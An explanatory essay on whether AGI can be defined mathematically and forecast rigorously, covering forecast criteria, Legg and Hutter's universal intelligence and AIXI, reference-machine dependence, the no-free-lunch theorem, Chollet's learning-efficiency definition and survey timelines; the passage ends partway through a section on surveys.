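# Can AGI be defined mathematically and its arrival forecast rigorously? The sceptical arguments and the replies

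## What a rigorous forecast of AGI would need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, but the exact meaning of the term is disputed. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist. Some timelines name a single year, while more careful ones give probabilities by year, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. Sceptics object that these figures have no mathematical basis because forecasters have not defined AGI and no tested law connects what they can measure now to the date it arrives.

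### The term and the systems

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the technology people now apply it to. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. They had to be able to do work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious.

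The term spread by another route, through a book on powerful AI that the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were trying to name around 2002. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that name in 2005. Goertzel did more than anyone to popularise the term, but he acknowledges that no real system will ever be totally general and that, outside highly abstract mathematics, nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means.

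Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs containing billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train on enormous quantities of text. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real one and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as writing code that must pass a test, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. Developers do not program the resulting abilities by hand, so they have to test a model to find out what it can do. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks such as answering exam questions or fixing software bugs.

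In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics this year. Opinions on how near this is to AGI vary widely. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* mentions prominent computer scientists who hold that large language models have already reached it. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, the head of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

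### Four requirements

A rigorous forecast has four parts:

1. an exact target, so that everyone can tell afterwards whether the event happened;
2. measured inputs;
3. a tested rule that leads from the inputs to the target;
4. stated uncertainty that past forecasts bear out.

The total solar eclipse that crossed Iceland and Spain on 12 August 2026 met all of them. At a given place the Moon either covers the Sun's bright disc or it does not. Astronomers have measured the motions of the Sun, Moon and Earth with great precision, and they calculate the shadow's path from those motions using celestial mechanics, which has been tested on many eclipses. The remaining errors are small and have known causes. NASA's *Solar Eclipse Search Engine* puts the limit of accuracy at the path's edges at about 1 to 2 kilometres, because the Moon's outline is uneven. Carter (2025), in *Most solar eclipse maps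 have a major flaw*, reports that observers who timed eclipses from the edge of the path found the Sun slightly wider than the value in use since 1891. Correcting for this moves the edge by up to 600 metres.

Even the path of an eclipse has no exact edge. The Sun has no solid surface and its light fades outwards, so a few hundred metres outside the calculated path nobody can say whether an observer will glimpse the corona. The Earth's rotation also slows irregularly, which makes it impossible to predict exactly. Espenak's *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions* tabulates the effect of this slowing over long spans. An astronomer who ignored it would misplace an eclipse of the year 1000 by about 7 degrees of longitude, and one of 2000 BC by about 226. These uncertainties don't make eclipse prediction less rigorous, because astronomers know which input is uncertain and roughly how much error it introduces.

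Tomorrow's weather is a messier case. Meteorologists measure the atmosphere at scattered points and run the equations of moving air and heat forward on a computer. Small errors grow, so nobody can prove that it will rain on Thursday, but forecasters can count their mistakes. In checks at around 120 sites in spring 2026, the Met Office, Britain's weather service, predicted the next day's maximum temperature to within 2°C in 95% of cases. For forecasts made five days ahead, the figure was 77%.

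Probabilities need a different check, since a single dry day does not refute a 30% chance of rain. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared almost 13 million rain probabilities with what fell at 734 American stations over two years. Write *f* for the stated chance, and let *x* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A set of forecasts is well calibrated if

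p(*x* = 1 | *f*) = *f* for every *f*,

which means that rain falls on 30% of the days for which the forecaster said 30%. Calibration alone is cheap. A forecaster who announces the long-run average every morning has it, and helps nobody. Bickel and colleagues therefore also computed a skill score,

SS = 1 − (mean of (*f* − *x*)²) / (variance of *x*).

The score is 0 for someone who always quotes the average and 1 for someone who is always certain and always right. The US National Weather Service scored 0.47 for the next day in the cool half of the year and 0.33 for three days ahead. The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead scored below zero, so viewers would have done better with the average. The official forecasts were also biased. In the warm season, the three-day forecasts gave rain an average chance of 16%, but it rained 22% of the time. Forecasts with such a bias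 can still meet a high standard, because users can see the bias in the record and correct for it.

People dispute all four requirements in the case of AGI, starting with the target. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that the report does not define AGI. This is an odd omission in a publication that marks its own predictions every year (of last year's ten, it counted two right, five partly right and three wrong). The expert panel LEAP defined AGI beforehand as AI that outdoes experts in the top tenth of their field in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Its median date was 2050. Without a definition from the report, nobody can tell whether the 23-year gap between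 the two forecasts reflects a disagreement about the future or only about the word.

Forecasters can measure computing power, spending and benchmark scores well enough, but there is disagreement over whether those scores capture the ability being forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines catch up with people and then pass them. They argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. If so, there is no single measure of how advanced a system is, and a forecaster who extrapolates one number needs to explain why it is the right one.

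A rule for predicting AGI's arrival from current data is even harder to establish. Researchers have fitted curves that relate a model's size, data and computing power to how well it predicts text, and others that track the length of the tasks models can complete. Even if a curve passes every test on its own quantity, the step from that quantity to AGI remains untested, because there is no earlier arrival of AGI to check it against.

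The same difficulty affects the stated uncertainty. AGI will arrive for the first time only once, if at all, so nobody can sort thousands of resolved AGI forecasts by probability and count how many came true, as Bickel and colleagues did with rain. But people can score forecasters on AI questions that have already been settled. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for the preceding 18 months. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, together with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd's own extrapolations from March 2025. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This is one writer's scoring of a single period of fast progress, and the questions are not independent, since a general acceleration would push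 all the answers the same way. The results still undercut the common assumption that a poorly founded AI forecast must overestimate progress.

### The sceptical argument

The case against timelines fits into five lines:

1. A rigorous forecast needs an exact target.
2. AGI has no exact definition, so it is not an exact target.
3. A rigorous forecast also needs a tested rule that leads from present measurements to the target.
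4. Nobody has such a rule for AGI.
5. Therefore no timeline is a rigorous forecast.

The reasoning is valid, and either the lack of a target or the lack of a rule would be enough on its own to reach the conclusion. A forecaster who follows LEAP and writes down a precise definition has therefore dealt with premise 2 but still has to answer premise 4.

A plain statement of the half about the target comes from Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay of April 2026. Nothing in mathematics, information theory or computer science, Adams writes, corresponds to "intelligence" in a way that would let anyone prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test a system for its presence. Abbreviations such as AGI only make an intuition sound technical. The word also shifts under pressure, because once people can systematise and measure a mental process they tend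 to stop calling it intelligence. Adams contrasts this with hardness. Computer scientists call a problem hard when they have strong theoretical grounds to doubt that any program, however clever, can solve it efficiently. (Adams grants that those grounds include a conjecture, P ≠ NP, that nobody has proved.)

Adams has inside knowledge of the field and a stake in it. Pebblebed's team page lists Adams as the founder of Facebook AI Research and a former chief architect at Slack, and in *Hello, World!* Adams describes Pebblebed as a venture capital firm and an AI research lab. The essay argues against people who want to halt or tightly restrict AI research, and a technology investor has reasons to dislike that programme. Those reasons don't determine whether the point about definitions is correct. But the essay doesn't cover dates, or whether a rule could lead to one, so it supports premise 2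 but not premise 4.

Adams goes too far even on definitions. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is an exact formula, whatever its other faults. A forecast also doesn't need a mathematical definition of what people care about. Meteorologists don't define bad weather mathematically. They predict measurable rain at a named station within a 12-hour window, and people decide for themselves whether that matters to their plans. An operational definition like this specifies which observation would settle the question. To defend premise 2, a sceptic therefore has to show that no observable event both allows a clear verdict and comes close enough to what people mean by AGI, which is harder than showing that "intelligence" is vague.

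### Three conclusions that people run together

People draw at least three different conclusions from the claim that no timeline is rigorous: that nobody can prove a date for AGI, that no probability of its arrival can be well founded, and that AGI is far away.

Nobody can prove when AGI will arrive, but this does little to undermine forecasters who give probabilities, just as weather forecasters can give a chance of rain tomorrow without proving that it will rain.

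The claim that no probability of AGI can be well founded is much stronger than the claim that its arrival can't be proved. Rain can't be proved in advance either, but rain probabilities are well founded because there is a long record of forecasts and outcomes. AGI timelines have no such record, so their reliability depends on how far success on nearer questions carries over. It is an open question whether someone who predicted benchmark scores well in 2025 can also predict a larger and vaguer event over a longer period. Sceptics therefore have good reason to distrust a timeline that distinguishes a 31% chance from a 34% one. A coarse judgement, such as that the chance of AGI by 2035 is neither negligible nor 100%, needs far less support.

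Neither of these implies that AGI is far away. That claim is also a timeline, and it has to meet the same requirements as "AGI 2027". If the term has no exact meaning, then "no AGI before 2050" has none either. If no tested rule leads from present measurements to AGI, then no tested rule shows that AGI is far off. Suppose a forecaster trusts a model that puts 90% of the probability between 2038 and 2042, with 5% on each side, and a sceptic then shows that the model is worthless. The forecaster would naturally spread the probability more widely, over both earlier and later years, which raises the chance of AGI before 2038.

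In the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the participant who signs as Tsvi argues only that AGI within ten years is not extremely likely. Tsvi is concerned that people who work on catastrophic risk neglect plans suited to a longer wait. Other sceptics say there is essentially no chance of AGI in the next several years. They may be right, but a probability close to zero is as confident a forecast as one close to certainty, and it needs evidence of its own, such as a specific obstacle that present methods cannot overcome.

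## Mathematical definitions of general intelligence

Researchers have written exact definitions of general intelligence and proved theorems about the best known of them. Adams, however, thinks that intelligence has no proper definition, and Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, holds that no satisfying definition of artificial intelligence exists. To be useful to a forecaster, an exact definition must also describe a quantity that somebody can measure, and a high value must correspond to what people mean by AGI.

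### Universal intelligence

The best-known definition comes from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The paper then defined each part of this phrase mathematically.

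An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing keys. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. On each turn, the environment produces an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so the designer of an environment can set any task by deciding what earns a reward.

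One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, a player who always says "one" wins half the rounds, while a player who always says "two" wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player would notice this after a while and switch.

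The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

The symbols mean the following:

- *π* is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, written as a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
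- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter admitted only environments in which the rewards, added up for ever, come to 1 at most. They set this cap to avoid needing a separate definition for every way of weighting later rewards against earlier ones. The weighting can change which agent is better. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900.

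Kolmogorov complexity measures how much pattern a string has by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. For most irregular strings of that length, no program much shorter than the string can print it.

The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight for every extra bit of program length. The weights must be unequal because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify this particular choice by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. For example, people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Both answers are consistent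 with the data, but people regard 10 as the intelligent one. Under the weights in Υ, agents that prefer simpler explanations do better on average.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all others. A crude program that records which rewards have followed which actions scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. A version that remembers the last two rounds scores higher still because it can also learn, for instance, to alternate between two actions.

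The top score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives each the weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)). After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. It then works through all possible future actions and responses, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under its weighted hypotheses. Other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow AGI, explains that none can achieve a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights.

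This answers most of Adams's complaint, since Legg and Hutter's definition has theorems and AIXI gives its exact upper limit, but it leaves open how to test a system.

### Why nobody can compute the score

If a program describes an environment, *K* is at most the length of that program. To show that no shorter program would do, someone would have to run all the shorter ones and check the results. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. Therefore, no program can calculate *K* for every environment. AIXI depends on *K*, so nobody can build it. Legg and Hutter add that even if *K* were known, calculating AIXI's expected future rewards would be infeasible in practice.

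Legg and Hutter defend their definition by distinguishing it from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians run a battery of tests and accept a sequence that passes them all. If they defined randomness as passing the battery, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed, and the definition would be useless. Legg and Hutter argue that researchers should likewise define intelligence as cleanly as they can and then keep looking for better tests.

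This is a good reason to keep the definition, but a forecaster still needs a number. Legg and Hutter sketch a way to get one by generating random programs as environments, running the agent in each, and weighting its results by program length. They suggest replacing *K* with a measure that a computer can calculate, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo had already built a similar test for passive prediction, the C-Test, from letter puzzles of known complexity. The puzzle a, d, g, j (the answer is m) has complexity 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g) has complexity 12. When people took the test, their results seemed reasonable. But it only tests sequence prediction, whereas universal intelligence also covers acting and dealing with the consequences.

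Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the measure into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They concede that this is difficult because the measure is "only asymptotically computable": calculations can approach the true value in the limit, but no finite calculation reaches it. Any score estimated from a sample also depends on which environments the testers draw and how long they let each program run. Genewein and colleagues describe approximations of AIXI that are certain to improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

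Genewein and colleagues also link AIXI to today's systems. They see a network that learns to predict enormous amounts of varied text as a limited approximation to AIXI's way of predicting, to which search or planning could be added. They call the arguments that this route could lead beyond human level "neither complete nor conclusive". Even if those arguments are right, they concern what the method could reach in the limit, so they don't provide the rule a rigorous forecast needs for deriving a date from present measurements.

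### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it, and this can determine which of two agents has the higher universal intelligence. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns a total reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, and agent B does the reverse. On one reference machine, the shortest program for environment 1 has 2 bits and the shortest for environment 2 has 5. On another, the lengths are swapped. Universal intelligence gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, so A scores higher on the first machine and B on the second.

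| Reference machine | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 5 bits | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.03 |
| Second | 5 bits | 2 bits | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.03 | 2⁻² = 0.25 |

A is eight times as intelligent as B on the first machine but one-eighth as intelligent as B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine matters more for universal intelligence than for many other uses of *K*. Any universal computer can simulate any other by running a translating program, so changing the machine alters *K* by at most the translator's length. A change of 100 bits makes no practical difference for an object whose shortest program has a billion bits. But universal intelligence has *K* in an exponent, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and 100 extra bits divide it by about 10³⁰. Most of the total weight also belongs to environments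 with short programs, for which 100 bits is a large change.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Hutter later helped to show how large it can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used a slightly different version of the measure, in which later rewards count for less, and proved several results. In each of them *ε* stands for any positive number, however small:

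- For every agent that a program can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score within *ε* of the maximum.
- For every version of AIXI, some reference machine gives it a score of *ε* or less, although the best agents on that machine score at least 1 − *ε*.
- If the machine used for scoring stays fixed, there is another machine on which someone could build AIXI so that its score falls within *ε* of the minimum.
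- If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, some reference machine makes all agents tie for first place.

AIXI's failure can be shown with an environment built around the first action AIXI would choose. In this environment, that action leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. One then chooses a machine that gives this environment the weight 1 − *ε* and shares the remaining *ε* among all other environments. AIXI gets no reward in the first environment, and its performance in the others can add at most *ε* to its score.

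Leike and Hutter use what they call a dogmatic prior to give an arbitrary agent a high intelligence score. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, such as doing nothing, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than *ε* reward from doing so. It never learns that the punishment isn't real, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out. This AIXI has the highest possible score under the same prior by definition, and a program that simply follows the policy behaves almost exactly like it, so the program's score is nearly as high.

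Leike and Hutter also showed that every agent is Pareto optimal, which undercuts another argument for AIXI. An agent is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. But for any agent and any rival, one can define an environment that leads both to the point where they first choose differently, and from then on rewards only the agent's choice. The rival therefore does worse in that environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

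The definition is still exact, because every agent has one definite score once a machine is fixed. The theorems show that some bad machine exists for each agent, but they do not rule out that ordinary machines agree about most comparisons that matter. Defenders of universal intelligence can therefore reply that only natural machines should count, and the ones in the proofs are plainly contrived. For example, the machine that makes all agents tie over *m* steps has no programs of *m* bits or fewer.

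"Natural" has proved hard to define. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's internal complexity, that is, its number of states and symbols. The physicist Markus Müller gave each machine a probability that depended on how easily other machines could simulate it, and looked for probabilities that would stay stable under this process. Leike and Hutter report that no such probabilities exist. They also consider admitting a machine only if short programs can translate between it and a standard machine in both directions, but somebody then has to choose the standard machine.

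That rule also excludes less than one might hope. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine with the dogmatic prior can imitate the normal one using a translator of −log₂ *ε* bits, rounded up. For *ε* = 0.001 this is 10 bits. The translator in the other direction must contain a description of the favoured policy, which is very short if the policy is "do nothing".

Researchers could also agree on a reference machine by convention, as they did with the length of the metre. This would give a forecaster an exact target. But switching from metres to feet doesn't change which of two tables is longer, whereas switching reference machines can reverse the order of two agents. Researchers would have to defend their choice of machine by showing that it ranks agents in roughly the order people expect, which would rely on the informal idea of intelligence that the formula was meant to replace.

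### What a high score would mean

To predict when AGI will arrive as measured by universal intelligence, a forecaster would need to know a person's score, which nobody knows. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they note that much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. They suggest that people might have less universal intelligence than some machine learning algorithms. If that were true, AGI would already have arrived by this measure at a time when no computer could hold a conversation.

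The reverse problem concerns AIXI, which has the highest possible score but starts with no knowledge of the world it is in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth would do better there than AIXI. Google's driving software, for example, would be far safer than AIXI would be when driving a car for the first time, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

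The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's decision to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. Simplicity may be a good guide for choosing between two hypotheses that fit the data, but the claim that an agent's skill in a game with two lines of rules should count for thousands of times more than its skill in a hospital needs a further argument.

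It isn't obvious whether to score a learning algorithm or a trained model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues compare it with a language model's design together with its training procedure, rather than with the finished model. Comparing AIXI with a trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, the trained model, being more specialised, may score higher on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to do better only as the set of tasks widens towards everything computable.

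Most people mean something narrower than that. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". If all other tasks were excluded, many of the theorems about AIXI would no longer hold. Those tasks could instead be given less weight. Either way, somebody has to decide which tasks interest people, since the formula doesn't specify them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

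Some sceptics go further and argue that general intelligence is impossible, and that AGI therefore has no coherent definition. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that any two methods of solving problems perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, discusses the theorem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

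A small example shows why. Let a problem be a string of three bits, where the solver sees the first two and must guess the third. The eight possible strings form four pairs that differ only in the last bit, such as 000 and 001. Whatever the solver guesses after 00, it is right for one of these strings and wrong for the other, and the same holds after 01, 10 and 11. Every method therefore gets exactly four of the eight strings right, whether it looks for patterns, ignores them or does the opposite of what they suggest. A method that does better than chance on some problems must do worse on others.

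It seems to follow that no intelligence can be truly general, and that human intelligence must be a specialised tool that happens to suit human problems. Chollet accepts the second point and gives evidence for it. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They pack shapes easily in two dimensions, with difficulty in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Athletes who run fast also tend to do well at other sports, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but no human body can cope with the surface of Venus.

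Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, made a similar case at the end of 2025. LeCun objects to calling human-level ability "general" because people are extremely specialised. His argument starts from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A simple visual task consists of sorting these patterns into two classes, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such tasks. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each storing 32 bits, can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) states, so it can perform at most that many tasks, which is a minute fraction of the total. In 2026 LeCun and several colleagues argued that AI research should embrace specialisation and stop pursuing generality.

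The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the tasks LeCun counts are lists that assign a class to each pattern without following any rule. Nobody has any reason to perform them, and no physical machine could store more than a vanishing fraction of them either. The theorem has the same weakness, because it depends on counting all possible problems equally, and the world is not a random draw from them. Chollet makes this point too, arguing that the laws of physics make the universe a special environment whose problems have a structure that a solver can exploit. In the three-bit example, if the strings 000 and 111 turn up more often than the rest, a solver that continues the pattern beats one that doesn't.

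The theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, because its weights favour simple environments. Equal weights would make every method equally good, so any ranking of agents depends on unequal weights. The reference machine matters so much because it determines those weights. On a machine that gives 001 and 110 the shortest programs, the solver that predicts patterns will break would rank first.

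A definition of AGI must therefore specify its range of problems. Chollet calls it unsound to pursue general intelligence in an absolute sense, but thinks it possible in theory to build machines that cover the human range of tasks and generalise within it at least as well as people do. Most forecasters mean something close to this by AGI. LeCun's objection would then be a reason to choose another name, but would not affect whether such a machine will exist by 2030 or 2060.

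### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet's own definition starts from the objection that researchers usually measure progress by skill, and developers can give a machine skill at a given task without making it intelligent. They can build in the solution by hand, as in a chess program full of expert rules, or supply unlimited practice data. Chollet points out that a program could master any video game by storing millions of game situations, each with a good response, and looking up the nearest match. It would fail as soon as the situation differed much from those in its memory.

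Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differ from its training. In the formula, an "intelligent system" goes through training on a task and produces a "skill program", which then faces new situations without further help. For tasks where the aim is to reach a sufficient level of skill, the formula is

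*I* = average over all tasks in the scope of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ].

Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value that the evaluator places on solving it. *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula after which the system reaches the required level, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit. The remaining terms all compare lengths of programs:

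- *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the shortest solution that is still missing if one has the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. It is 0 if the training examples give everything away.
- *P*, the priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before training began.
- *E*, the experience, is the amount of relevant and new information that the system received during training, again as a proportion of the solution's length.

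Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 100 bits. Two systems both start with 20 bits of it, so *P* = 0.2, and both have *GD* = 0.4. The first system needs 30 bits of relevant experience to reach the required level, and the second needs 60. If both always succeed, and *ω* and *θ* are 1, the first scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8 and the second 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5, because the first needed less experience to reach the same skill.

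Chollet's treatment of simplicity differs from Legg and Hutter's. In his example, a point at −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and a point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on a third point, at −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that a system which always produces the simplest program consistent with its data can do well only on tasks with no generalisation difficulty. This objection is weaker against AIXI, which keeps all the hypotheses that fit the data and gives the simpler ones more weight.

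The two definitions share a measurement problem. *GD*, *P* and *E* all contain Kolmogorov complexities, and they refer to the shortest of all possible solutions, which nobody can identify in general. Chollet mentions only optimising a "computable approximation" of the formula. The lengths again depend on a reference machine, although this matters less when the solutions are long, because the formula divides one length by another. Chollet also considers it generally impractical to quantify everything a system knows at the start, and recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge.

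Chollet designed a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to apply the idea. Each task shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and has three attempts. The rules draw only on basic notions that people have from infancy, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and some tasks are kept secret so that developers can't prepare for them. These precautions limit *P* and *E* but don't measure them. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, and it isn't used in the formula.

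How well that percentage reflects general intelligence is an empirical question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the approach may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. Chollet himself says a good benchmark needs evidence of how success on it relates to success on a range of real-world tasks. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions the definition behind the benchmark. The speaker doubts that the sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

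Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on whether it is defined by how efficiently a system learns or, as in everyday use, by what the system can do. Many forecasters would say that AGI had arrived if a system could do almost any office job on the day of its release. But if that system had trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, it might score poorly by Chollet's formula because it needed so much experience. A machine that learned as efficiently as a child but had not yet been taught anything would score well, but it would have no immediate effect on the economy.

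### Later proposals

New formulas keep appearing. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), from October 2026, divides the useful structure that a system gains while learning by the physical work it dissipates in the process:

*I*_eff = Δ*C*_u / *W*_diss.

For machines of the same type, one can express this in bits per joule. The paper separates the rate of learning from the amount of structure a system already has. A system that no longer learns has zero efficiency at that moment but not zero intelligence, which avoids the awkward conclusion about the office worker. To apply the formula, however, one must first decide which structure is useful and then count it.

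*A Matter of Time* (2026) adapts Chollet's idea to living things. It multiplies the gain in competence by a measure of how well the system keeps itself going, then divides the result by the sum of the data, energy, development and time required. Adding these quantities requires a common unit, so the ranking depends on how much weight a year of development gets relative to a gigabyte of data, much as it depends on the choice of reference machine in other definitions.

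*From AGI to ASI* contains no newer formal definition, although Legg and Hutter are both among its authors. Genewein and colleagues return to the 2007 score, say that they don't use it literally, and describe AGI informally as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They leave this description loose because universal intelligence forms a continuum. They argue that the exact score at which AGI begins therefore doesn't need to be fixed, as long as superintelligence lies well above it.

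That is reasonable in a report about what comes after AGI. The threshold matters more in a timeline, because AGI arrives on the date some system crosses it. Forecasters could ignore the choice of threshold if machines went from the lowest plausible one to the highest within six months, but if that took twenty years, two people who made identical predictions about the technology could give dates for AGI twenty years apart.

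## Definitions that compare machines with people

Most forecasters compare machines with people, whose abilities researchers can observe and test, and rarely use Legg and Hutter's formula or Chollet's. They have to decide whether to compare tasks, jobs, earnings or mental abilities, and which people to take as the standard, and these decisions can move a forecast by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

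*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that wording matters. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which asked about human-level AI in two ways. The survey asked 1,714 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked 774 about "full automation of labour", which arrives when engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Under both definitions, respondents were asked to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

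| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The two dates should nearly agree, because an occupation consists of tasks. An electrician reads plans, runs cables, tests circuits and talks to customers. If machines can do each of these things better and more cheaply, they can do the electrician's job. The same holds for every other job, so

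P(every occupation by year *t*) ≥ P(every task by year *t*).

The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, and could be earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet the respondents put it 69 years later. By comparison, the 50% date for every task moved by 13 years between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

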